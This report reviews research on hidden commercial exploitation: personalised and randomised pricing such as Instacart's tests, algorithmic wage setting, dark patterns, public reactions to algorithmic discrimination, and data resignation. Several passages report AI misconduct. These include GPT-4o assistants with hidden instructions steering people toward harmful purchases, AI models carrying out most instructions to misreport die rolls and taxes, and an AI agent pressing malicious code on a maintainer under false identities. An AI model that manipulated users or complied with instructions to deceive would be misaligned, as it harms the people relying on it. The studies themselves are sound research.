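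These are sellers' claims, and the report has no figures on how many customers paid more. The FTC could publish only information that did not reveal companies' secrets, so all its examples are hypothetical. Some of the companies denied that their tools were for setting individual prices. The report is good evidence that businesses can buy such tools, but not of how often they use them to overcharge customers.

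In one example, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a special offer because it expects them to buy anyway, and sends the discount codes to customers who seem likely to stop shopping there. A shop that can tell when a customer has stopped comparing prices could likewise charge her more. Her dependence would then be the reason the shop picked her, as well as making the exploitation harder for her to notice.

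She would have great difficulty finding out. Even if she compared listed prices with a friend, they might match, because the difference can be a coupon that only the friend received. The FTC's second inquiry, opened in October 2026, covered such coupons too. According to *Let's Try This Again* (2026), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the FTC's orders count coupons, special offers and bonuses as part of pricing.

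### Instacart's random prices

Companies also show people different prices at random. The best-documented case is Instacart, an American platform for ordering groceries. In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and a third partner had volunteers fill the same basket from the same shop at the same time and send in screenshots. *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) reports that 437 people took part and 193 of them sent in evidence complete enough to analyse.

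About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest. At one shop in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79. According to the report, the cost of a whole basket differed by about 7%. Instacart had explained on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment", and that each would see only small changes on a few products.

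The researchers found no meaningful differences in price by shoppers' age, race, gender, income or, where they had asked about it, previous use of Instacart. This fits Instacart's statement that it had assigned customers to prices at random, to learn how sensitive shoppers in general were to the price of each item, and had not used personal information. But with 193 people spread over five tests, the researchers could have missed a modest difference between groups.

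Random and personalised prices are unfair in different ways, if they are unfair at all. A shop that assigns prices at random does not charge anyone more for being hurried, loyal or bad at arithmetic, and a customer who pays more for eggs may pay less for crackers. She could still complain that the shop experimented on her without asking. The shop may also use the results to raise the prices of the products customers are least willing to give up, though Instacart said the results helped retailers decide where to lower prices. With personalised prices, a shop can charge more to the particular people it expects to accept a higher price.

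The report estimates that the differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the roughly $17,400 it spends on groceries. But 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so a family would lose that much only if it got the most expensive basket every time, which is unlikely under random assignment. Instacart disputed the figure on similar grounds.

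Shoppers could not have discovered Instacart's price tests from their own screens, but any two who compared prices had a good chance of noticing. At a Safeway in Seattle, one brand of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of the volunteers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for the remaining 62%. Two random volunteers would have seen different prices for the crackers about 55% of the time, and they could have compared the other items in their baskets too. Instacart had offered the tests to retailers since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Customers presumably had little reason to compare prices, since most people assume that everyone in a shop pays the same.

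In December 2025, within weeks of the results becoming public, Instacart announced that it was ending all such tests and that two families ordering the same items from the same shop at the same time would see the same prices. Exploitation that no single customer can see can therefore still be exposed. A few hundred people with screenshots revealed this practice, but they could not tell how many customers it had affected, and Instacart declined to disclose the number.

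### Finding a difference without finding the reason

Personalised prices are harder to expose, because two people who find they are paying different amounts still don't know why. The newspaper article *FTC probes data-driven pricing* describes a 2026 Consumer Reports test in which customers checked the same Uber and Lyft rides within minutes of one another on 30 routes. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. Both companies said they did not use personal data to set basic fares but did use it for discounts. Fares also change with demand from one minute to the next, so customers cannot tell whether such a gap comes from personal data, changing demand or some other rule.

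People who look for exploitation can also see it where there is none. The Points Guy's *Are airlines actually using your personal data to set 'personalized' prices?* quotes Garrett Scott, an economist who studies air fares. He says travellers fear that a fare has gone up because they searched for it earlier, but he is not convinced they are right. Fares also change as seats fill up, and a traveller who searched again an hour later would see the same rise. Airlines deny that they set personalised fares. Scott also points out that targeted offers can save customers money when demand is low.

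To settle such disputes, someone has to see the data that go into the price. The FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft, Instacart, Walmart and three airlines, to hand over this kind of information in an inquiry announced on 28 October (FTC, 2026). The orders are not findings of wrongdoing. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman who launched the inquiry, had dissented from the decision to publish the 2025 findings, so concern about the practice has continued under new leadership.

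### Pay that only one worker sees

The same techniques can set wages. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal drew on several years of research among ride-hailing drivers in California. By the title phrase she meant paying people different hourly amounts for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and draw on data about demand, location and each worker's behaviour. Drivers could not predict what they would earn, and some compared the work to gambling.

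Suppose an app's records show that one driver accepts almost any trip for $9, while another turns down everything under $11. The company could offer the first driver $9 and the second $11 for the same trip, and keep the extra $2 whenever the first driver accepted. She would be most exposed if she depended on the app because she needed money quickly or had no other job to go to. The FTC is now asking about this. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into ‘Personalized Pricing’ And Gig-Worker Compensation Practices* (2026), a law firm's account, lists a worker's record of accepting offers among the information that companies could use to set pay.

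Dubal's research is good evidence of how drivers experience their pay, but interviews cannot reveal the formula behind it. Unpredictable earnings could result from a formula that exploits each driver's habits, or from one that treats every driver alike while demand rises and falls. It is also harder for drivers to compare pay than for grocery shoppers to compare prices. Two shoppers can put the same eggs in their baskets at the same moment, but two drivers seldom get offers for the same trip from the same place at the same time. Many drivers were paying attention and suspected that the app was treating them unfairly, but they could not prove it.

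### Designs that push people in plain sight

A dark pattern is a design that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for an extra charge or a cancel button in faint grey type. Most dark patterns are visible on the screen, so they are a good test of whether people notice exploitation that they could see.

Linda Di Geronimo and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, examined 240 popular mobile apps and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them. They then tested 589 people, most of whom did not recognise the dark patterns in the apps they were shown. People who had been told about dark patterns did better. Kerstin Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people and got more encouraging results. The respondents knew in general that manipulative designs influenced them and often recognised particular examples.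 But they were unsure what harm the designs could do, and knowing about the influence did not enable them to resist it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A survey about manipulative design tells people what to look for, and Di Geronimo and colleagues found that people recognise more of these designs once they have been told about them. In everyday use, nobody tells them. Both studies predate chatbots like ChatGPT and concern designs that are the same for everyone and don't respond to what users say.

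Some designs mislead people in ways they can't detect, however closely they look. In the Instacart tests, everyone at one Seattle shop paid $3.99 for a box of crackers, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93 for some people, $5.99 for others and $6.69 for the rest. Shoppers could see the advertised discount, but not that others were shown a different discount on the same crackers.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

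A chatbot can do more than a ticked box because it can respond to a person's doubts. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed decisions with an assistant running on GPT-4o. Some discussed purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

In each case, participants read about a person's needs and four ways to meet them, only one of which was good. For the purchases, the bad options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the budget allowed, and one that was cheap at first but required a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One assistant was neutral and tried to help. A second was manipulative, with a hidden instruction to promote a particular bad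 option. A third had the same instruction and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the purchase decisions, participants moved towards a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, so the difference was at least 24 points. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% for the manipulative assistants and 12.8% for the neutral one. Part of the difference is that the manipulative assistants gave people less help. They moved people to the best purchase in only about 5% of cases, compared with 31.7% for the neutral assistant.

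The e-book study left open whether the promoted option was worse for readers. In this experiment it was, because Sabour and colleagues designed it to be. But participants spent no money and were choosing among unnamed products for an imaginary person, so they may have seen little reason to argue with the assistant. The two studies are more convincing together than either is alone, because the e-book readers' choices had real consequences and the participants in this experiment made choices that were clearly worse.

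Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In comments on purchases, 13.2% of those with the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics and none of those with the neutral assistant. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives, so others may have had suspicions they did not mention. Adding the tactics seems to have made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective. In the emotional decisions, fewer than 10% of participants with either manipulative assistant mentioned a hidden motive, which was not reliably different from the 2.5% with the neutral one.

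These participants could have protected themselves without seeing anyone else's screen. The budget, the subscription fee and the lack of reviews were all in the descriptions they had read before the conversation began. They had also already rated the options without help, so they could have asked why an assistant was pushing them to change their minds about a product that cost too much. People can defeat this kind of manipulation by paying attention, as a software maintainer did in 2026 when, according to the UK AI Security Institute, he rejected malicious code that an AI agent had pressed on him under false identities.

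## Why a wrong done by a machine provokes less anger

Suppose the shopper learns that manufacturers have been paying for places at the top of her assistant's list. Her response depends partly on how angry she is. Angry customers complain, demand refunds and warn other people, and are more willing to take the trouble to leave. If people are less angry when software cheats them than when a salesman does, the software's owner will face fewer of these consequences even after customers find out.

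*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) compares reactions to the same discrimination against women in hiring when a person does it and when a computer program does it. People were less angry at the program, a difference the researchers call the "algorithmic outrage deficit". Such discrimination is not necessarily exploitation.

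### Eight studies of biased hiring

In most of the eight studies, participants read about a fictional software company called AeonTech, which received many applications from women for engineering jobs but hired almost none. Each applicant first got between one and five stars, and only those with the most stars went on to a hiring committee. Some participants read that a human-resources specialist had systematically given women fewer stars than men. Others read the same about a self-learning algorithm. The researchers took the idea from a recruitment program that Amazon developed, later scrapped, and says it never used.

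In the main test of anger, 770 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they were angry, outraged and disgusted at the discriminatory actions. The average was 73.4 among those who read about the specialist and 61.1 among those who read about the algorithm, so the algorithm still made people fairly angry. The gap is 0.42 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen reader from the specialist group would be angrier than one from the algorithm group about 62% of the time.

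Bigman and colleagues had first tested 240 people and found a gap that could have been chance, so they registered a plan to recruit more. Adding participants after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, but the final result was strong, and five further experiments also found a gap. These gaps ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations and appeared for race and age discrimination as well. The smallest came from the largest sample, 1,503 people in Britain. In that sample, the gap was clear among men but uncertain among women, whom the discrimination harmed. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that victims react like onlookers.

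People who understand algorithms were also less outraged by a machine's discrimination than by a person's. The researchers asked 155 technology workers at five Norwegian companies to imagine that either a program or a "Mr. Davie" had been marking down women's applications at their own firm. Outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 for the program and 6.60 for Mr. Davie, a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. The gap was larger among workers who said they knew a lot about AI and absent among those who said they knew little. But workers judging the program and those judging Mr. Davie did not differ significantly in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, audit its hiring and recruit more women, or in whether they wanted the culprit replaced. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people can feel somewhat less anger and still demand the same remedy.

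The study that measured anger at the company directly also did not find less of it when an algorithm was responsible. Its 458 participants rated their anger at AeonTech before and after they learned about the discrimination. At first, those who read that the company screened applicants with an algorithm were angrier than those who read that it used a specialist (23.6 against 11.4 out of 100). News of the discrimination then raised anger by about 41 points where the algorithm was responsible and 49 where the specialist was, bringing the scores to 64.5 and 60.2, a difference that could be chance. People were apparently readier to excuse the algorithm's bias, but they resented the decision to use an algorithm. When another group judged two companies side by side, they were slightly harsher on the one with the biased specialist (59.7 against 54.4). They also gave a company less credit when an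 algorithm, rather than a person, had increased the number of women it hired.

The last study tested views on legal liability. After reading the AeonTech story, 225 men learned that rejected applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination. Support for holding it liable averaged 66.6 out of 100 if the specialist had given the ratings and 49.1 if the algorithm had. This gap of 0.61 standard deviations is one of the largest in the research, partly because of how the question was worded. Participants had to decide whether the company meant to discriminate, and a reasonable juror might see less evidence of intent in the output of a self-learning program. American law also allows some claims against hiring practices that put women at an unjustified disadvantage, regardless of intent, but the study did not cover those.

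### Whether a missing motive explains the deficit

Bigman and colleagues argue that people judge a wrongdoer partly by motive. A person who marks women down may dislike women, but most people doubt that a program dislikes anyone. In the main test, participants rated how sexist, prejudiced or hostile to women the culprit was, giving the specialist an average of 74.7 and the algorithm 59.4. When the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the gap in outrage disappeared. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who are already angry may be quicker to call the culprit sexist.

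A better test is to change the apparent motive and see whether the anger changes. The researchers asked 783 people in the United States and Canada to imagine that the discrimination happened at Amazon. Some of those who read about a biased program also learned who had written it. In one version, the programmers worked for a firm founded and run by men. It was notorious for being hostile to women, and it systematically paid men more. In another version, the firm was founded and run by women and paid men and women equally.

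| Who marked women down | Average outrage (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.85 |
| A program by a firm known for sexism | 5.83 |
| A program, with nothing said about its makers | 5.52 |
| A program by an egalitarian firm | 4.96 |

Knowing about the programmers' sexism therefore made readers as angry at the program as at a person. But readers may have been angry at the firm for how it treated its staff, and that anger may have affected how they judged everything it made.

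To get round this problem, Bigman and colleagues left the programmers out and described the algorithm as more or less like a human being. As they had predicted, people rated it as more prejudiced when told that it formed tastes and opinions (59.8 against 46.4). They had also predicted more outrage, but found no increase (51.8 against 52.1). They suggest that people also trust and forgive human-like machines more, and that this cancelled the extra anger. This may be right, but they proposed it only after their prediction had failed. There is better evidence that people care about the motives of those behind a machine than that they care about motives they attribute to the machine itself.

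If so, the outrage deficit may be smaller for exploitation than for discrimination. Prejudice is hard to find in a program, but a commission gives the owner of a shopping assistant an obvious reason to skew its rankings. A shopper who knows about the commission can see a motive, and that motive belongs to a company run by people. She is more likely to excuse the assistant if she sees that its suggestions are poor but doesn't know that anyone gains from them. None of the eight studies described a company that profited from its algorithm's bias, so this is a guess.

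### Later experiments and real cases

Later research has not settled how general the deficit is. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. But Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, found that 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by officials. The Dutch tax authority, partly with the help of an algorithm, had recently caused a scandal by wrongly pursuing thousands of parents over childcare benefits. That may have taught people there not to treat an algorithm as neutral, though the two surveys also described different wrongs, and respondents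 had different kinds of government in mind.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster that shares an author with the original research, conflicts with even the finding about motives. Across its four studies, 1,252 people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than humans who had done the same thing. A researcher who had presented people with many scenarios involving either a machine or a human told City Journal, in *Man Judging Machine*, that people mostly judged the two "quite similarly" in cases of bias.

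Opinions also depend on what people have just been thinking about. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Those who first considered that human recruiters might discriminate became less concerned about discrimination by AI. A company accused of running an unfair system could exploit this effect by reminding the public how unfair people can be.

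Most of these participants were judging what had happened to somebody else. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, asked people to imagine decisions that affected them personally. In one of their six experiments, 421 Americans imagined that either a manager or an AI system had settled their dispute with a colleague over a bonus. Those who lost rated the AI about half a point fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, and people who thought the process fairer were more willing to accept the result. Among those who won, the ratings did not reliably differ. Results were similar for Americans and people from other parts of the world, and whether the bad news was a lost bonus or dismissal after a car accident.

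Another of these experiments had a real, if small, consequence for participants. After 218 students took a test of clicking on dots, the researchers told them all that they had done badly and must complete five more practice rounds. Some believed that an AI had decided this, and others that a research assistant had. Those who believed it was an AI considered the decision fairer. Students who considered the decision fairer also tended to do better in the final round, which Choi and Chao interpret as greater effort. Their explanation, which resembles the one for the outrage deficit, is that people regard AI as unemotional and therefore less likely to hold something against them. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers reminded participants that AI can be biased.

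Evidence from real cases is much weaker. Bigman and colleagues suggest that Amazon's recruitment program caused less outrage than accusations that Walmart had underpaid women and passed them over for promotion. But Amazon says it never used its program, whereas the complaints against Walmart came from employees, so the cases differ in much more than whether an algorithm was involved. People have also been angry at machines in plenty of real cases. Choi and Chao mention warehouse workers who protested against targets set by algorithms and drivers who sued because algorithms had dismissed them. These cases show that the deficit doesn't prevent protest, but nobody can say how much more people would have protested if a manager had made the same decisions.

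People also have to notice a wrong before they can be angry about it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, only 54 of the 130 participants who used a biased hiring algorithm noticed that it unfairly favoured some applicants. Participants in the other studies didn't have to notice discrimination themselves, because the researchers told them it had occurred.

### People who cheat through a machine

The person who profits may also feel differently when a machine does the work. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked 597 people to report the results of ten die rolls. They earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on. Honest reports would have earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

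The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to report them in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of examples, which ranged from honest reports to all sixes. A third group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" and left the details to the program.

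| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train it | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same. The figure for the dial may overstate how many people set out to cheat, because it counts everyone who didn't turn the dial all the way to accuracy as dishonest. But the pattern held when the researchers instead measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the real ones.

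Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction makes cheating more comfortable. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can't avoid seeing that it is a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell himself that he never asked for a lie. But they also measured participants' moral emotions in many ways and found no clear pattern. The experiment shows that people cheat more through certain kinds of machine, but not that they cheat more because they feel less guilty.

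How people give their instructions also matters. When participants wrote to a person or an AI model in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for dishonest reports, and in the die task they were no more likely to ask the AI than the person. In another task, participants had to declare their earnings and pay a 35% tax to the Red Cross. They intended an AI to declare 82.9% of the money and a person to declare only slightly more, 85.0%. Delegation can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people who had to contribute to a common fund to avert a shared loss cooperated more when artificial agents acted for them.

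Humans and machines differed most clearly in how often they obeyed. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. Four AI models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% of such instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The best remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of each request, which an owner who wants to cheat would leave out. An owner who relies on sales staff to deceive customers risks some of them refusing or talking to a journalist, and a compliant machine removes much of that risk.

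Weaker guilt in the person who uses a machine is different from weaker anger in the person it harms. Guilt can stop someone from cheating, while anger leads people to punish him afterwards. Either can be weak without the other. An owner may, for example, feel no shame about a scheme that infuriates his customers. But a vague goal could weaken both. If the owner of the shopping assistant tells it only to maximise sales, he never has to instruct it to deceive anyone, and a customer who later looks for the person who decided to cheat her won't find such an instruction.

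### When the nearest person takes the blame

People who don't get angry at a machine may instead get angry at whoever was working with it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

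Even when the public is very angry, a crumple zone can direct that anger at the wrong person, whereas the outrage deficit reduces it. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's records after a programmer has approved the command. The agent's seller can point to the approval, and the programmer looks careless, even though nearly everyone in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. Angry claimants may shout at a benefits clerk who can't overrule the system, because they can't meet the people who designed or bought it. In Britain, sub-postmasters took the blame for shortfalls created by faulty accounting software, and the public paid little attention for years.

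Elish drew her argument from case histories, and experiments support only part of it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that when people considered an AI's decision unfair or harmful, they blamed its designers and users more but hardly changed their opinion of the AI itself. Blame therefore moves from the machine to people, but not only to those closest to it. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes a possible reason from research by Stuart and Kneer, who found that people were less willing to blame an AI for a bad outcome than for a neutral one, perhaps because a bad outcome makes them look for someone they can properly hold responsible, such as the AI's creator.

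Organisations may avoid some responsibility by buying a system instead of building it. Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that Dutch citizens held a public body more responsible for a discriminatory algorithm if it had built the algorithm itself than if an outside company had. Neither might then be held fully responsible, since the public body could blame its supplier and the supplier could point out that it didn't make the decisions. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) adds that people who run such systems can avoid feeling guilty by wrongly treating the program as morally responsible.

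### When machines make people angrier

In several kinds of experiment, people judge machines more harshly than humans. In the best-known experiments, on "algorithm aversion", Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, with money at stake. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

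Algorithm aversion can coexist with the outrage deficit, because people can lose confidence in an adviser without being morally angry with it. They may forgive a person's slip because everyone makes mistakes, but expect a machine to be accurate. When a wrong looks deliberate, they may see malice in a person but not in a machine. An owner who blames an overcharge on a software error might therefore escape some anger but lose his customers' confidence, which will hurt him less if they depend on the system. Algorithm aversion also requires people to see the machine's mistakes, and most participants in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments got no feedback that would have revealed them.

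People also object when a machine watches and judges them. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) asked 157 students to think up ideas for a theme park during a video call. The students believed that either a research assistant or an AI was monitoring them, and after three minutes they were told they weren't producing enough ideas. When asked for feedback on the study, 30.9% of those who believed an AI was monitoring them criticised the surveillance, compared with 6.6% of those who believed an assistant was. In the next task, the AI group produced an average of 6.1 ideas and the other group 8.4.

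The assistant had delivered the message in person, while the AI's message arrived as text. In a second experiment with 117 people, the researchers made the two conditions almost identical, and the gap in criticism shrank to 11.7% with the AI against none with the assistant. Students with the AI still produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7) and felt less free. But some of them may have been franker about a machine than about a research assistant whose feelings they might hurt. They may also have produced fewer ideas because they were distracted rather than resisting, and their sense of freedom did not explain why they produced fewer.

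The purpose of the monitoring also mattered. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm analysed their calls. If the aim was to evaluate them, they felt less free under the algorithm than under a person. They were also slightly keener to quit, though that difference could be due to chance. If the aim was only to help them improve, neither difference appeared.

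These students and the losers in Choi and Chao's experiments were all directly affected, so the difference between onlookers and victims can't fully explain the conflicting results. More likely, the two groups were judging different things. Someone who gets a single unwelcome decision may ask whether the decider was biased, and a machine seems less likely to be biased because it has no feelings. Someone under constant observation may worry about being misunderstood, and a machine then seems worse than a person because it appears unable to make allowances. If this is right, a driver whose app watches and scores her all day may resent it more than she would a human supervisor, while a shopper would be more inclined to excuse one bad recommendation from an app than from a person.

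People can also excuse a particular machine and still think worse of machines in general. In one experiment in *The AI Double Standard*, participants judged an AI less harshly than a human for the same immoral behaviour. But one AI's bad behaviour lowered their opinion of all AIs, whereas one human's did not lower their opinion of all humans. An owner who uses an AI to exploit his customers might therefore also damage the reputation of honest competitors.

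### Whether dependence weakens anger

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether depending on a machine makes people less angry when it wrongs them. Participants in the hiring studies judged companies they had never dealt with, and the students on the video call met their supposed AI monitor for only a few minutes. The Norwegian workers who knew most about AI showed the largest outrage deficit, but a person can know a lot about AI without depending on it.

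Dependence could weaken the shopper's anger or strengthen it. She might look for excuses for an assistant she can't easily give up, because it is unpleasant to rely every day on something that cheats her. Or she might be angrier than a new customer, because she has trusted it for two years and gave up her alternatives to do so. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to rely on an assistant or do without it for several months. They would then tell everyone about the same hidden commission, attributing it to a salesman for half of each group and to software for the other half. If dependence weakens anger at machines in particular, the difference in anger at the salesman and the software should be larger among those who had come to rely on the assistant.

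## Why people who know about exploitation carry on

When the shopper learns that manufacturers pay for places on her assistant's list, she may be annoyed but still ask it to recommend a vacuum cleaner the following week. This may be because she feels only weak anger at a machine, or because the assistant is hard to leave. But people also keep using systems that they resent and could easily give up. Some think any alternative would treat them the same way, and others have grown attached to the system.

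Marketers have long offered a simpler explanation, that customers know the terms and like them. If someone gives a supermarket her shopping history for a discount, they argue, she must value the discount more than her privacy.

### Wanting control and not expecting it

Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015), in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, tested the marketers' explanation in a telephone survey of about 1,500 American internet users. According to Penn Today's *Penn Study*, the university's account of the survey, 91% disagreed that a discount makes it fair for a company to collect information about them without their knowledge, and 71% disagreed that free Wi-Fi makes it fair for a shop to monitor what they do online. A smaller majority, 55%, objected to a shop building a picture of them to improve its service. About 4% accepted all three trades.

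The researchers counted people as resigned if they agreed that they wanted control over what marketers knew about them online and that they had come to accept that they had little control. In total, 58% agreed with both statements.

Turow, Lelkes and colleagues repeated the test with 2,014 American adults in August and September 2022 and classed 74% as resigned (*Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, 2023). Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* presents this as a large rise. However, the test's second statement had changed from "come to accept" to "come to believe", and a person who refuses to accept her lack of control may still believe that she lacks it. People also answered the first survey by telephone, while about 95% answered the 2022 survey online. Either change could account for some of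 the rise.

Resignation can make it sensible to accept an offer one dislikes. Suppose the supermarket offers the shopper $5 a week to link her purchases to her name. If she thinks it will get the same information from her bank card anyway, refusing costs her $5 and protects nothing. She would turn down the same offer if she thought refusing would keep her purchases private. Her acceptance therefore reflects her expectations of the supermarket and is weak evidence of how much she values her privacy.

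When the researchers described a similar supermarket offer in 2022, 47% of people accepted it. Of those, 81% were resigned, while only half believed in such trades. Turow and colleagues conclude that people who give up their data are far more likely to do so out of resignation than because they think the trade is fair. But 74% of the whole sample was resigned, so about 74% of those who accepted would have been resigned even if resignation made no difference. Resigned people were still more likely to accept. The published percentages imply that about 51% of them did, compared with about 34% of everyone else. The two motives also overlap, because at least 31% of those who accepted must have been resigned and also believed in such trades.

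The test also doesn't measure whether people have given up. A privacy campaigner who wants control and knows she lacks it would also count as resigned. In the 2022 survey, 46% agreed with a different statement, that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their data, which is closer to a belief that resistance is pointless. By that stricter measure, resignation is common, but most Americans are probably not resigned.

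### Ignorance, bargains and indifference

A person who keeps using a system could also be unaware of what it does, happy with what they get in return, or indifferent to being exploited. Each explanation predicts different behaviour if the person's circumstances change.

| Why she carries on | She learns about the commissions | An honest assistant appears that is just as easy to use | Someone proposes a law against hidden commissions |
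|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know about them | Looks for another assistant | Switches once she knows | Supports it once she knows |
| She thinks the bargain fair | Changes nothing | Stays unless it is better value | Sees little need for it |
| She doesn't care | Changes nothing | Has no particular reason to switch | Has no strong view |
| She is resigned | Is annoyed but changes nothing | Switches if she believes it is honest | Supports it |
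| She is attached to her assistant | May look for excuses for it | Stays | Supports it if she can keep her assistant |

Ignorance is widespread. In 2022, 77% of people correctly answered no more than nine of 17 true-or-false questions about online data. Only 28% knew that travel sites that compare air fares don't have to include the lowest ones, and 38% knew that online shops may legally charge people different prices based on their location. People who wrongly believe that the law protects them have less reason to check.

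Knowledge does not seem to protect people from resignation. The survey's percentages imply that about 77% of people who passed the quiz were resigned, compared with about 74% of those who failed. In 2015, people who knew more about marketers' methods were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for their data. This is evidence against ignorance as the main explanation, but it doesn't show whether people are resigned or think the bargain is fair. A well-informed customer might accept because she thinks refusing is futile, or because she has worked out that the risk to her is small.

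Few people claim to be indifferent. In 2022, 18% of respondents agreed that they didn't care what companies learned about them online, while 80% thought that this information could hurt them. People may exaggerate their concern in a survey, where doing so has no consequences, so how they act when refusing becomes easy is better evidence. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Analytics firms gave varying estimates but generally found that most users who saw the question refused. Many of them had presumably put up with tracking for years, which fits resignation better than indifference or contentment. Still, refusing had no downside that they could see, so it doesn't show how much they would have given up to avoid tracking.

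Resigned people have lost faith in their ability to protect themselves, but they still object and want someone else to act. In the 2022 survey, 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information. Since 74% were resigned, at least 53% of the sample must have been both resigned and in favour of urgent regulation.

*Data capitalism and the user*, by Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini, describes much the same attitude among Germans. It uses the term "privacy cynicism" for a mixture of uncertainty, powerlessness, mistrust and resignation about how companies handle data, and offers this as one explanation of why people's worries about privacy hardly predict what they do to protect it. Other explanations are that people weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, that they lack the necessary skills, or that their concern depends on the situation, and more than one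 explanation can apply to the same person.

### Do companies cultivate the feeling?

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that "digital resignation" is a rational response to surveillance, and that companies help produce it through routine practices and benefit from it.

A customer might spend 20 minutes looking for the setting that stops a company from selling her data, find three with similar names, change one and see no difference. She may not try again. Route Fifty's *Why people don't demand data privacy* (2025) cites research by Draper and Turow that companies often make opt-out settings confusing on purpose, and that this can discourage people from using them. The article calls the resulting helplessness "data disaffection" and distinguishes it from apathy, because disaffected people still have strong feelings about what companies do.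 So small prompts to choose differently will probably achieve less than removing whatever made people feel helpless.

Even the term "privacy policy" may contribute. Many of these policies let a company share or sell personal information, but only 44% of people in the 2022 survey knew that a site with a privacy policy might still share theirs. A customer who thought the policy protected her, and later learns that it allowed the company to sell her information, has some reason to conclude that precautions are useless.

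Draper and Turow's article proposes that corporate practices cause resignation, but the surveys do not test this. Researchers could test it by randomly giving people either a simple opt-out or a convoluted one, then checking months later whether those given the convoluted one were more likely to have stopped trying to protect their data on unrelated sites. *Inequalities in Privacy Cynicism* (2024) describes a wider set of causes, including pressure from other people, cultural expectations, lack of money and weak political influence. A teenager whose friends all use one app may feel she has no choice but to use it, even if its privacy settings are excellent. A company could also demoralise people without intending to, if it keeps a confusing opt-out page simply because fewer people opt out that way.

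### Attachment to a companion

Unlike resigned users, who would leave if they thought it would help, attached users want to stay. Many people now talk to chatbots as friends, therapists or romantic partners, and some benefit from it. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI's emotional effects, found that AI can provide support and relieve stress but can also lead to dependency and unhealthy attachment.

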